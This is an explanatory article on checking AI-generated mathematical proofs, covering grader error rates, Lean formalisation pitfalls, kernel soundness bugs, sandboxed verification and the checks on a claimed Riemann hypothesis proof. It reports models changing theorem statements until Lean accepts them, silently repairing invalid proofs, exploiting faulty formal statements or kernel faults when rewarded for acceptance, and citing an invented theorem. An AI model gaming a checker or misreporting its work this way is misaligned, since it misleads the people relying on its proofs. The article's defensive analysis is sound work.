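Hard2Verify suggests that a grader's accuracy depends on which model wrote the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. The three models that wrote the solutions also graded them, and all three caught errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. A grader tested on a weak model's proofs may therefore miss more errors in a strong model's. A grader can also do well on an old test set and much worse on a newer one. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model that scores steps, had a harmonic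 mean of 78.3% for finding first errors on the older benchmark ProcessBench but only 37.3% on Hard2Verify.

A modest change in the grader's error rate can matter more than the sampling error. Suppose the grader in the example passes 40% of a new model's proofs. If it passes 20% of the model's invalid proofs, as before, about 27% of the model's proofs are valid. If it passes 30% of the invalid proofs, about 15% are valid, and if it passes 10% of them, about 35% are valid.

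Small checks won't reliably detect such a change. Even with 100 invalid proofs from each model, a difference between error rates of 20% and 30% would be statistically significant less than half the time. When comparing two systems, it is therefore safer to audit a random sample of each system's proofs than to apply one set of error rates to both.

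## Checking a proof in a formal language

Model graders make mistakes, and experts have to spend a lot of time to measure how many. A proof assistant leaves much less doubt about the reasoning, because its kernel checks every step by fixed rules.

### A theorem in Lean, line by line

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof. It states that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```lean
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat) (ha : a % 2 = 0) (hb : b % 2 = 0) :
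    (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by
  omega
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces a and b as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), which Lean calls `Nat`. Two assumptions follow, labelled `ha` and `hb`, that a and b each leave remainder 0 when divided by 2. The symbol `%` gives the remainder. The second line gives the conclusion, that a + b also leaves remainder 0. The formal statement ends at `:=`, and the proof comes after it.

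The word `by` introduces a list of *tactics*, which are instructions for building the proof. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tactic as an operation that turns one *proof state* into another. A proof state lists the goals still to be proved and the assumptions available for each. Here the third line proves the only goal with `omega`, a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic. The proof is then complete because no goals remain.

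Like every tactic, `omega` has to produce a *proof term*, a full record of the argument in Lean's basic language, and the kernel checks that record. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a variable declared as a whole number holds one. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore doesn't threaten the soundness of the system. Without `hb`, the statement would be false, since 2 + 1 is odd, and Lean would report an error.

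Suppose the author had typed `% 3` instead of `% 2` throughout. `omega` would still find a proof and the kernel would accept it, but the theorem would be about multiples of 3. A reader therefore needs to know both whether the proof establishes the formal statement and whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim. The kernel checks only the first, and does so reliably unless the kernel itself has a fault.

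### Formal statements that go wrong

A typing error like that is easy to see. Other errors come from conventions that differ between Lean and ordinary mathematics. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. The claim that 6 divides n³ − n is unaffected, because n³ is never smaller than n. But if a translator swaps the terms and writes n − n³, the result is 0 for every n, and Lean will accept a short proof that 7 divides it. In ordinary arithmetic, n = 2 gives −6, which is not a multiple of 7. Declaring n as an integer avoids the problem.

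Lean also defines x/0 as 0. This is often harmless. For example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds even when c is 0, because both sides are 0. But in ordinary mathematics the only solution of (x² − x)/x = 0 is x = 1, while Lean also accepts x = 0 because it defines 0/0 as 0. The statement that 1 is the only solution is therefore false in Lean, and the wrong answer "0 and 1" can be proved.

The designers of proof assistants have reasons for such conventions. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, objects that a third truth value for undefined statements would mean giving up classical logic. A contributor to *Division and Mod by 0*, a discussion about the proof assistant Rocq, argues that the convention doesn't weaken a proof, because the proof must also cover the zero case. That is right about the proof, but a reader can still misunderstand the statement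 by taking `/` to mean ordinary division.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they make every conclusion provable. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that x⁴ = 4, where x is a number with x² = 2. If the translator declares x as a natural number, no x satisfies the assumption. Lean will accept a proof that x⁴ = 4, but it will also accept a proof that x⁴ = 5. A reader can rule out a contradiction by finding one example that satisfies all the assumptions.

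Leaving out a condition can make the formal version of a true theorem false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (in the real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. The formal version must state that the set isn't empty, a condition people rarely write down. Without it the statement is false, because the empty set is compact but has no point where the function could attain a maximum.

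Another faulty translation of the same theorem changes the order of the quantifiers. The theorem says that there is an x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. The faulty version says that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. This mistake is more dangerous than the missing condition. People tend to notice a false translation because every attempt to prove it fails, but one that is too easy can be proved, and the kernel accepts the proof.

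### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, to settle a question that Paul Erdős had posed in the 1990s. Aristotle produced a proof in Lean within hours. The proof was correct, but the problem was much easier than the one Erdős had probably intended.

The problem starts with whole numbers d₁ < d₂ < … < dᵣ, all at least 3, for which

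1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

Erdős Problem 124 is the question of whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of given numbers dᵢ, using each power of each dᵢ at most once. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a collection of conjectures stated in Lean, gives two versions. The version that Aristotle proved allows the power dᵢ⁰, which is 1. The other allows only powers from dᵢᵏ upwards, for a given k ≥ 1, and requires that the dᵢ have no common factor.

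Allowing 1 makes the proof short. List all the powers in order of size, with repeats, and go through them one at a time. Let M be the next power on the list and S the sum of those already used. For each d, the powers already used are 1, d, …, dᵐ⁻¹ for some m, and they add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1). Since dᵐ is still to come, it is at least M, so this sum is at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these up over all the dᵢ gives

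S ≥ (M − 1)(1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)) ≥ M − 1.

So M is at most S + 1. If the powers already used can make every number from 0 to S, then including M extends this to every number up to S + M. The process starts with M = 1 and S = 0 and never stops, so it reaches every natural number. In the version without d⁰, the smallest available power is at least 3, so no sum equals 1 and the argument fails at its first step.

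Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, gives the history in the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). Erdős and three co-authors asked the harder version in a 1996 paper. Erdős alone asked the easier version in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997, and Bloom speculates that Erdős may have miswritten it. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, says that Erdős omitted a key hypothesis and that without it the problem follows from a known result.

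Comparing the Lean code with the wording of the problem would not have revealed this, because Aristotle had proved the problem as it was worded. Only somebody who knew the 1996 paper, or noticed how easy the problem was, could have seen that the wording itself was doubtful. Another Erdős problem, number 480, is a clearer case of bad translation: the mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement.

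### How often automatic translation fails

Language models now write many formal statements. The automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language is called *autoformalisation*. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often it changes a statement's meaning by asking AI systems to formalise, but not prove, 227 statements from university textbooks on algebra, topology and analysis.

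The team first tested whether each translation *compiled*, meaning that Lean found it well formed. Two model judges then graded its faithfulness, and the team accepted it if both gave at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of 59 cases, this procedure agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. The last column below shows how many of the rejected translations turned out, on closer review, to be wrong:

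| System | Compiled, of 227 | Accepted | Rejections confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 198 | 131 | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 3 of 29 |

At least 27% of the compiling statements from GPT-5.2 with tools were wrong. Feedback from Lean had the largest effect of any tool. It lets a model revise its code until the error messages disappear, but the model can remove an error message by changing the meaning of the theorem. On its own, this feedback raised the number of compiling statements from 54 to 203, and the number that compiled but that the judges rejected from 9 to 76.

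Some of these errors are hard to see. One textbook theorem says that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translated statement, but it doesn't contain the identity. One of the three human reviewers and one of the two model judges gave this translation full marks.

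The newer models did much better. Confirmed errors make up about 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's compiling statements and 1.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's. These are lower bounds, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations. The review of the rejected translations was also weaker. People did it for GPT-5.2 with tools, but two language models did it here, one of them Opus 5.5 itself. In a test on human-labelled cases, those two reviewers had missed about one error in six. The textbooks are public, so GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 may have seen them in training. Error rates could be a good deal higher on research papers, which use less standard definitions.

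Checking translations automatically is difficult because a claim can have several correct formal versions. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) notes that accepting every translation that compiles as correct includes wrong ones, while requiring a provable match with one reference statement rejects correct ones that are worded differently. When Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations, a program that searches for Lean proofs could prove the two equivalent in only 113, though the rest may well be equivalent too.

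### What to check before relying on a formal proof

A reader doesn't have to follow a formal proof in order to rely on it, even if it runs to millions of lines. The work lies in reading the statement and finding out what it depends on:

1. Read the formal statement and every definition it uses, including the types of the variables. Try a few small cases, and find an example that satisfies all the assumptions.
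2. Look for placeholders. The word `sorry` tells Lean to accept a claim without proof, with a warning.
3. List the axioms with the command `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name.
4. Compare the statement with one that somebody else wrote independently.

Definitions need checking because an AI system may have written them as well as the proof. *Toward Automated Novelty Verification with Lean 4* (2026) describes a series of files that compiled without stating the intended theorem. One was empty. Another defined "congruent number" as `True`, a statement that always holds. After the developers added a check for that, the system produced a correct definition but left out the theorem.

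Searching one file for `sorry` can miss a gap in another result that the theorem uses. Lean's manual warns that the editor's check marks appear even when there is such a gap. The theorem's axiom list shows the gap as `sorryAx`. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, the list should contain no axioms other than the three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

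Any other entry in the axiom list is an assumption that the author has added, and a false one makes everything provable. In an example from Lean's manual, an added axiom leads to a proof that 2 = 5. Some additions are defensible. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, can imagine a proof that takes one important earlier result as an axiom because formalising it would be too hard, but he thinks that each axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The list doesn't show assumptions written into the theorem itself, so a theorem with contradictory assumptions can have a list with no added axioms.

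For the last check, a trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A program then confirms that the submitted file proves exactly that statement. Axiom Math's *verify proof* works this way and also compares the definitions, so if the trusted file defines `foo` as 5, the submission must do the same. Comparator and SafeVerify are similar. These tools prevent an AI system from changing the theorem unnoticed, but they can't detect a mistake in the trusted file.

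This works best for famous conjectures. In the discussion that Rute started, Elliot Glazer says that people have thoroughly examined Lean's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Timothy Chow adds that an ordinary lemma in a new paper is considerably harder, because the average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper.

### Why the written proof may still be wrong

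Even if the formal statement is faithful, the kernel has checked only the formal proof. A paper published with it may contain a different argument, which may be invalid.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT an invalid proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took the Lean file as a check on the written proof would have passed an invalid argument.

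The team found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives in terms of another function and its first m + 4 derivatives. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because its bound requires m + 5 derivatives of the second function. The paper's proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/|k|³, while the Lean proof uses one whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which takes an extra derivative. A bound on the fluid's pressure and its proof also differ between the two versions.

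None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. A weaker lemma can be enough to prove the final theorem, as it evidently was in the Lean version. But the Lean code doesn't verify the lemma as printed, so anyone who wants to use that lemma has to check the written proof.

A model translating a proof into Lean repairs errors because its task is to produce code that Lean accepts. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives students feedback by translating their proofs into Lean one step at a time. One of the system's requirements is faithful translation, because silent repairs would keep students from seeing whether it had understood and checked their own reasoning. Silent repairs are also a problem for grading, since they can make an invalid step look valid.

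### Using Lean to check single steps

Lean can still help to grade a written proof if the translation stays close to each step. Suppose that a proof derives B from A and then C from B. A formal proof that A implies C doesn't show that either step is valid, because it may go by another route. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore built FaithSieve to check small steps separately:

1. A language model breaks the proof into small steps, recording the assumptions and the goal before and after each one.
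2. It picks out suspicious steps and writes down what each would have to establish. For a division into cases, for instance, the cases must cover every possibility.
3. It translates that claim into Lean and scores how faithful the translation is. A translation with a low score goes back for revision, and FaithSieve doesn't use it as evidence unless it improves.
4. A proof-searching program tries to prove the claim, or to disprove it if it looks false.

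The faithfulness score is √(P × C) × H, where P measures how well the code preserves the assumptions, C measures how well it preserves the conclusion, and H measures the overall match. All three lie between 0 and 1. If the code kept only half of the assumptions and was perfect otherwise, the score would be √0.5, or about 0.71. When the search finds neither a proof nor a disproof, FaithSieve treats the result as inconclusive, because a failed search doesn't show that a step is wrong.

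The team tested FaithSieve on 350 proofs of olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory. The task was to name the first wrong step or recognise that the proof was valid. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 72.3% of the proofs when it simply read them and on 81.4% as part of FaithSieve. When the team relaxed the faithfulness requirement, the rate fell to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4 on its own, so formal evidence from unfaithful translations apparently did not help.

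FaithSieve's benefit varied by area in a test on 200 university-level proofs. It graded all 40 linear algebra proofs correctly, compared with 87.5% for GPT-5.4 alone. It raised accuracy from 68% to 80% in real analysis and from 50% to 60% in convex analysis, but made no difference in convex optimisation. Each area had only 20 to 50 proofs, so these figures are rough. An older model, GPT-4o, wrote all the test proofs, and errors in proofs by current models may be harder to find.

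### Cost and coverage in 2026

Producing a complete formal proof has become much faster. The Indian Express reports that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 11 days is elapsed time and leaves out the cost of the computing, but the difference is still very large.

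Coverage remains uneven. These examples come from The Indian Express, from Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, from the discussion of Erdős problem 124 and, for differential equations, from *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier--Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026):

| Area | Examples | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Kepler conjecture | About 20 work-years and 500,000 lines |
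| Number theory | Prime number theorem | Volunteers' work over a long period, finished at a 2025 workshop |
| Number theory | Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days and 13 million lines, by Claude |
| Elliptic curves | Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | In November 2025, Mathlib lacked two definitions needed to state it |
| Partial differential equations | De Giorgi–Nash–Moser theory, Landau damping, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result | Formal proofs of major modern theorems are very recent |

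The gap for elliptic curves shows that stating a theorem formally can be an obstacle, as well as proving it. If Mathlib lacks a definition, somebody has to write it, and readers then have to check it. Formal proofs are therefore easiest to assess in areas such as elementary number theory and combinatorics, where the objects are simple and the definitions already exist.

Many AI-written results have no formal proof. OpenAI's collection of mathematical manuscripts, released in October 2026, listed 719 main results after three withdrawals, and 300 of them (42%) had been formalised in Lean. Readers depend on people or model graders to check the arguments for the rest.

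The same limits affect benchmarks. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, ask AI systems to prove or disprove 68 open Erdős problems in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. No expert has to mark the proofs, and there is no answer key to leak. But Joseph Myers notes that a similar collection of formal conjectures is heavily biased towards areas for which Mathlib already has the definitions. A score on such problems is weak evidence about areas whose problems are hard to state in Lean.

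## How far the proof checker itself can be trusted

The programs that check formal proofs can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that could make its kernel accept false theorems. Four months later, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read in full, relying on that kernel and several others to check it.

A human or model grader passes some share of invalid proofs, and an audit can estimate that share. A fault in a proof checker's kernel is different, because a kernel that accepts one contradiction, such as 0 = 1, will accept a proof of anything. An honest author may never run into the fault, but someone who knows about it can exploit it. A long record of handling ordinary proofs correctly is therefore weak evidence that the kernel will reject a dishonest one.

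### Kernel, surrounding software and submitted code

The kernel is the smallest part of Lean that a reader has to trust. The rest of Lean reads the source code, runs the tactics, loads earlier results and reports the outcome. A sound kernel rejects any invalid proof that a faulty tactic produces, but it can't protect against other software changing what reaches it or misreporting its result.

The third part is the code that comes with the proof. Lean is a general-purpose programming language and authors can write their own tactics, so building a submitted proof runs the author's code on the reader's computer. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a set of instructions for rebuilding one Lean proof, warns that malicious code in Lean or in the submission could spoil the verification or destroy files.

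This danger mattered less when people wrote all the proofs, because few of them had reason to deceive their own checker. A model that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its code would benefit from a fault just as a dishonest author would, even if nobody intended it. In December 2025 Rute worried about AI systems exploiting Lean's quirks, either by placing contradictory variables before the theorem or by using a real fault in the kernel. He added that this had been rare so far.

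### Checking the proof away from its author's code

The main defence is to separate the proof from the program that produced it:

1. Build the submitted code in a *sandbox*, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine.
2. Export the result as a raw proof, a long list of definitions, statements and proof terms that contains nothing to run.
3. Compare the exported theorem, and every definition it uses, with a trusted statement, and check its axioms.
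4. Run the kernel on the export in a separate process.
5. Run other kernels on the same export.

Hostile code can still run in the first step and might tamper with the export, but that doesn't matter if the later steps work. An export that contains a valid proof of the right statement proves the theorem, however it was produced, and those steps should reject any other export. The reader still has to rely on the trusted statement, the comparison tool and the kernels, but no longer on the author's code.

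Official support for this procedure is recent. In May 2025, Rute proposed that Lean adopt a tool to check exported proofs in a trusted kernel and track their axioms. SafeVerify already existed, but it had no official backing and he thought it might rely on buggy components. In December, he described Comparator, the tool now meant for this purpose, as at best in beta. By July 2026, Comparator was the recommended way to check possibly dishonest proofs, according to Lean's release notes.

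### Two repairs in one week

Those notes accompanied the first repair, on 22 July. Patrick Hulin had found a kernel fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The fault allowed hostile code running in the same process to make the kernel accept any theorem. The developers pointed out that such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and that Comparator was not affected. The fault made no difference to anyone who followed the steps above.

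The second was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

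The developers attribute the bug to a missing check in the kernel, according to their account excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour and released a repaired version of Lean the same day.

The developers classed the fault as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code before it reaches the kernel, did perform the check that the kernel lacked, so the fault is no reason to doubt older proofs written in the usual way. But according to Lean's release notes, a dishonest author could exploit it even when the reader used Comparator. Comparator isolates a proof from its author's code, which can't help when the fault is in the kernel.

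A second kernel is supposed to catch this, but the false disproof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did make the check that Lean's kernel had left out, but it had an unrelated fault, and the file exploited both faults. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, which was repaired about a week before the Lean fault was discovered. A reader with an up-to-date copy should have seen the two kernels disagree.

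It is unclear how one file came to hit two separate faults. According to skybrian's excerpts, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that both faults surfaced together because models had become good enough to find them. The two explanations are compatible. People had been using models to look for such faults for some months, including a search of Rocq and Lean with Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

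The developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct faults, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, promised more testing and more independent checkers. Since July, reporting that a second checker accepted a proof has meant little unless the report also gives the checker's version.

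### How much a second kernel adds

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for using several kernels, that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This works well against honest mistakes, because a mistaken proof would pass only if it happened to trigger an unrelated fault in each kernel. But a proof built to exploit a known fault in each of two kernels will pass both every time, as the Collatz file did. Against such proofs, the second kernel only makes it harder to find faults to exploit.

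Kernels also differ in how independent they are. Lean4lean is a second kernel, written in Lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper that introduces it, acknowledges that there are reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent checker, but notes that a kernel written in Lean can be formally verified. Lean4lean is partly a port of the official kernel and inherited the July fault, while Nanoda, which was written separately in another language, did not.

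Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. This is a stronger defence than adding more kernels, because it rules out whole classes of faults, including ones nobody has thought of. The guarantee assumes that the usual axioms of set theory are consistent and, like any proof about a program, doesn't cover faults in the computer that runs the checker.

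The Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on a common set of test proofs, 97 invalid and 150 valid. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of one another. These are the results for five of them:

| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected, of 97 | Valid proofs accepted, of 150 | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | 97 | 150 | None |
| nanoda | 97 | 148 | Declined 2 valid |
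| lean4lean | 97 | 143 | Wrongly rejected 7 valid |
| con-leche | 94 | 144 | Declined 3 invalid and 6 valid |
| con-ron | 94 | 144 | Declined 3 invalid and 6 valid |

None of the five accepted an invalid proof, while the lowest-ranked entry accepted six. Declining a proof is inconvenient, but it doesn't let an invalid one through. The identical totals for con-leche and con-ron suggest that they share a design, so passing both may be weaker evidence than passing two independent checkers. A perfect score also shows only that a checker avoids the faults people have thought to test for. The arena also shows where checkers disagree, and Lean's developers noted in June 2026 that these disagreements expose bugs that neither checker would catch alone.

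### The Riemann hypothesis: who wrote the statement

Checking Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and released on 20 November 2026, involved all of these defences. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. No team could have read it in a few days, so confidence in the proof depended on the theorem's statement and the checkers.

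The statement was the easier part because Alpöge used one already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). A list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics also used it.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and encodes how the primes are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the trivial zeros. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is that any other input where the function is zero, excluding 1, has real part 1/2. It excludes 1 because the ordinary function is undefined there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, as it does for division by zero. Members of the Lean community read these definitions by hand and agreed that they express the classical hypothesis.

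There was also an indirect test of the statement. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to *Robin's inequality*, which says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than

e^γ · n · ln ln n,

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For n = 10,080 the divisors add up to 39,312 and the bound is about 39,878. By combining Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalisation, volunteers obtained a Lean proof of the inequality. A reader who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can check this statement instead, since it needs only divisors, logarithms and one constant. If the definition were wrong, it would be surprising for it to lead to exactly the classical inequality.

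### Which checks ran

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks, and other volunteers ran their own. By the morning of 22 November, according to Maier, they stood as follows:

| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all the files | Errors and missing parts | Passed |
| Comparing the Mathlib files with the official ones | Altered definitions | Identical |
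| Listing the axioms of the five main theorems | Hidden assumptions | Only the three standard axioms |
| Rebuilding in a sandbox | Interference during the first build | Same exported proof |
| Comparing the theorems with trusted statements | A changed claim | Passed in two separate tools |
| Replaying each file in Lean's kernel | Invalid steps | Accepted |
| Running nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron | Faults in Lean's kernel | Accepted by all four |
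| Running Lean's kernel on the full export | Invalid steps, away from the submitted code | Unfinished |
| Kernel stage of the main Comparator run | The same | Unfinished |

TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* adds that dozens of people built the library independently and got the same proof file.

The extra kernels mattered here because some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip Lean's front-end checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. Skipping them is legitimate and saves time on a proof this long. But the front end had kept the July fault out of ordinary proofs, so this proof depended on the kernels more than most do.

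Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says the proof can be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right, but a mistake in the statement would also make it wrong. The Collatz file shows that checkers can fail simultaneously, but it got past only two kernels, one of them out of date. A false proof here would have had to get past Lean's kernel, nanoda and two checkers with a formal guarantee. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Sutherland put the chance of anything "fishy" at about zero. Given the checks, Sutherland's estimate seems closer to right.

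### What the joint statement certified

In a joint statement on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative backed the joint statement. Mint adds that the checks were run on an inert export to protect them from any malicious code in the source files.

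The statement names Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier lists that run as unfinished the next morning. Somebody may have completed it on another machine, or the statement may refer to the file-by-file replay. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalised mathematics, had said that he was waiting for the Comparator run. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, because four other checkers had already accepted the proof, but it's a reason to cite the certificate for its conclusion and the log for exactly which checks ran.

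The two organisations' certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's archive has four more theorems, which state the *generalised Riemann hypothesis* for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the checks in Sutherland's log covered all five theorems, so the evidence for these four is also strong.

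None of the five theorems covers the larger families of functions that mathematicians often mean by "generalised Riemann hypothesis". In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says only that he expects the method to reach the extended hypothesis with more time. Anyone who wants to treat a result as unconditional because "the generalised hypothesis is now proved" must first check which version that result assumes.

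### A proof that nobody can yet explain

The checkers establish that the theorem follows from the axioms, but they don't explain why it is true. Alpöge has published only a four-page note on the ideas. He says in a footnote that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it yet. Several reports put a prose version at 250,000 pages, but Alpöge has since apologised for a joke about that figure, so it deserves little weight.

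Work on an explanation has started. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft guide to the methods, according to unwire.hk. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team compressed the proof to some 76,000 lines and found it correct. If so, more than 99% of the original was unnecessary, and people could realistically study the rest. The article doesn't name the team, so the result still needs confirmation.

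The theorem may also have a second proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo has released a manuscript of more than 900 pages, written without AI, but he says it is incomplete and has gaps. A finished version would confirm the result without relying on any proof checker.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but told BBC News that the prize rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". IBTimes Australia reported in December that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete.

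## Judging a claimed proof of a new result

A grader who receives a claimed proof of a new result has no answer key, reference solution or marking scheme. The grader does not know for certain whether the statement is true or which step of a proof should be difficult. Somebody may also have proved it already, so the grader has to check whether the result is new as well as whether the proof is valid.

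### Quick checks before slow ones

It saves time to do the quick checks first:

1. Fix the exact claim.
2. Search for earlier proofs.
3. Test special cases and consequences.
4. Find the step that carries the difficulty.
5. Send that step to specialists.
6. Formalise that step, or the whole proof.

Good examples of each come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems questions whose answers they have found but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes ten questions from February 2026, and *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten more from June.

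One February question asked for a single function W that works for every π in a large family. Some attempts used a different W for each π, which is a much easier problem with a known solution, and not all of them stated the change. Determining exactly what must be proved also requires knowing the field's conventions. Another question concerned semisimple groups, which specialists in that setting assume to be linear without saying so. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that a model checking an answer can easily mistake that unstated assumption for an error.

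A literature search can show that a result is already known. It can also show whether the cited papers contain what the proof takes from them. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered a geometry problem by citing a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had posed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved.

Guth's problem compares two four-dimensional boxes, with sides R₁ to R₄ and S₁ to S₄. One inequality in it is

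R₁R₂R₃R₄ > k · S₁ · S₂^(1/2) · S₃^(3/2) · S₄,

where k is a constant. Enlarging both boxes by a factor c multiplies each side of this by c⁴, because the exponents on each side add up to 4. Another system's attempt contained two inequalities whose left sides grew by c⁴ and whose right sides grew by c⁵. No such inequality can hold at every scale, so a referee could reject both without following their derivation.

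Another quick check is to find where a proof uses each assumption. For example, a proof that 24 divides n³ − n for every odd n must be wrong if it never uses the fact that n is odd. One February question was about an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's strategy couldn't have worked, because the inequality is false for polynomials in general and the strategy didn't use the fact that combining two real-rooted polynomials gives another.

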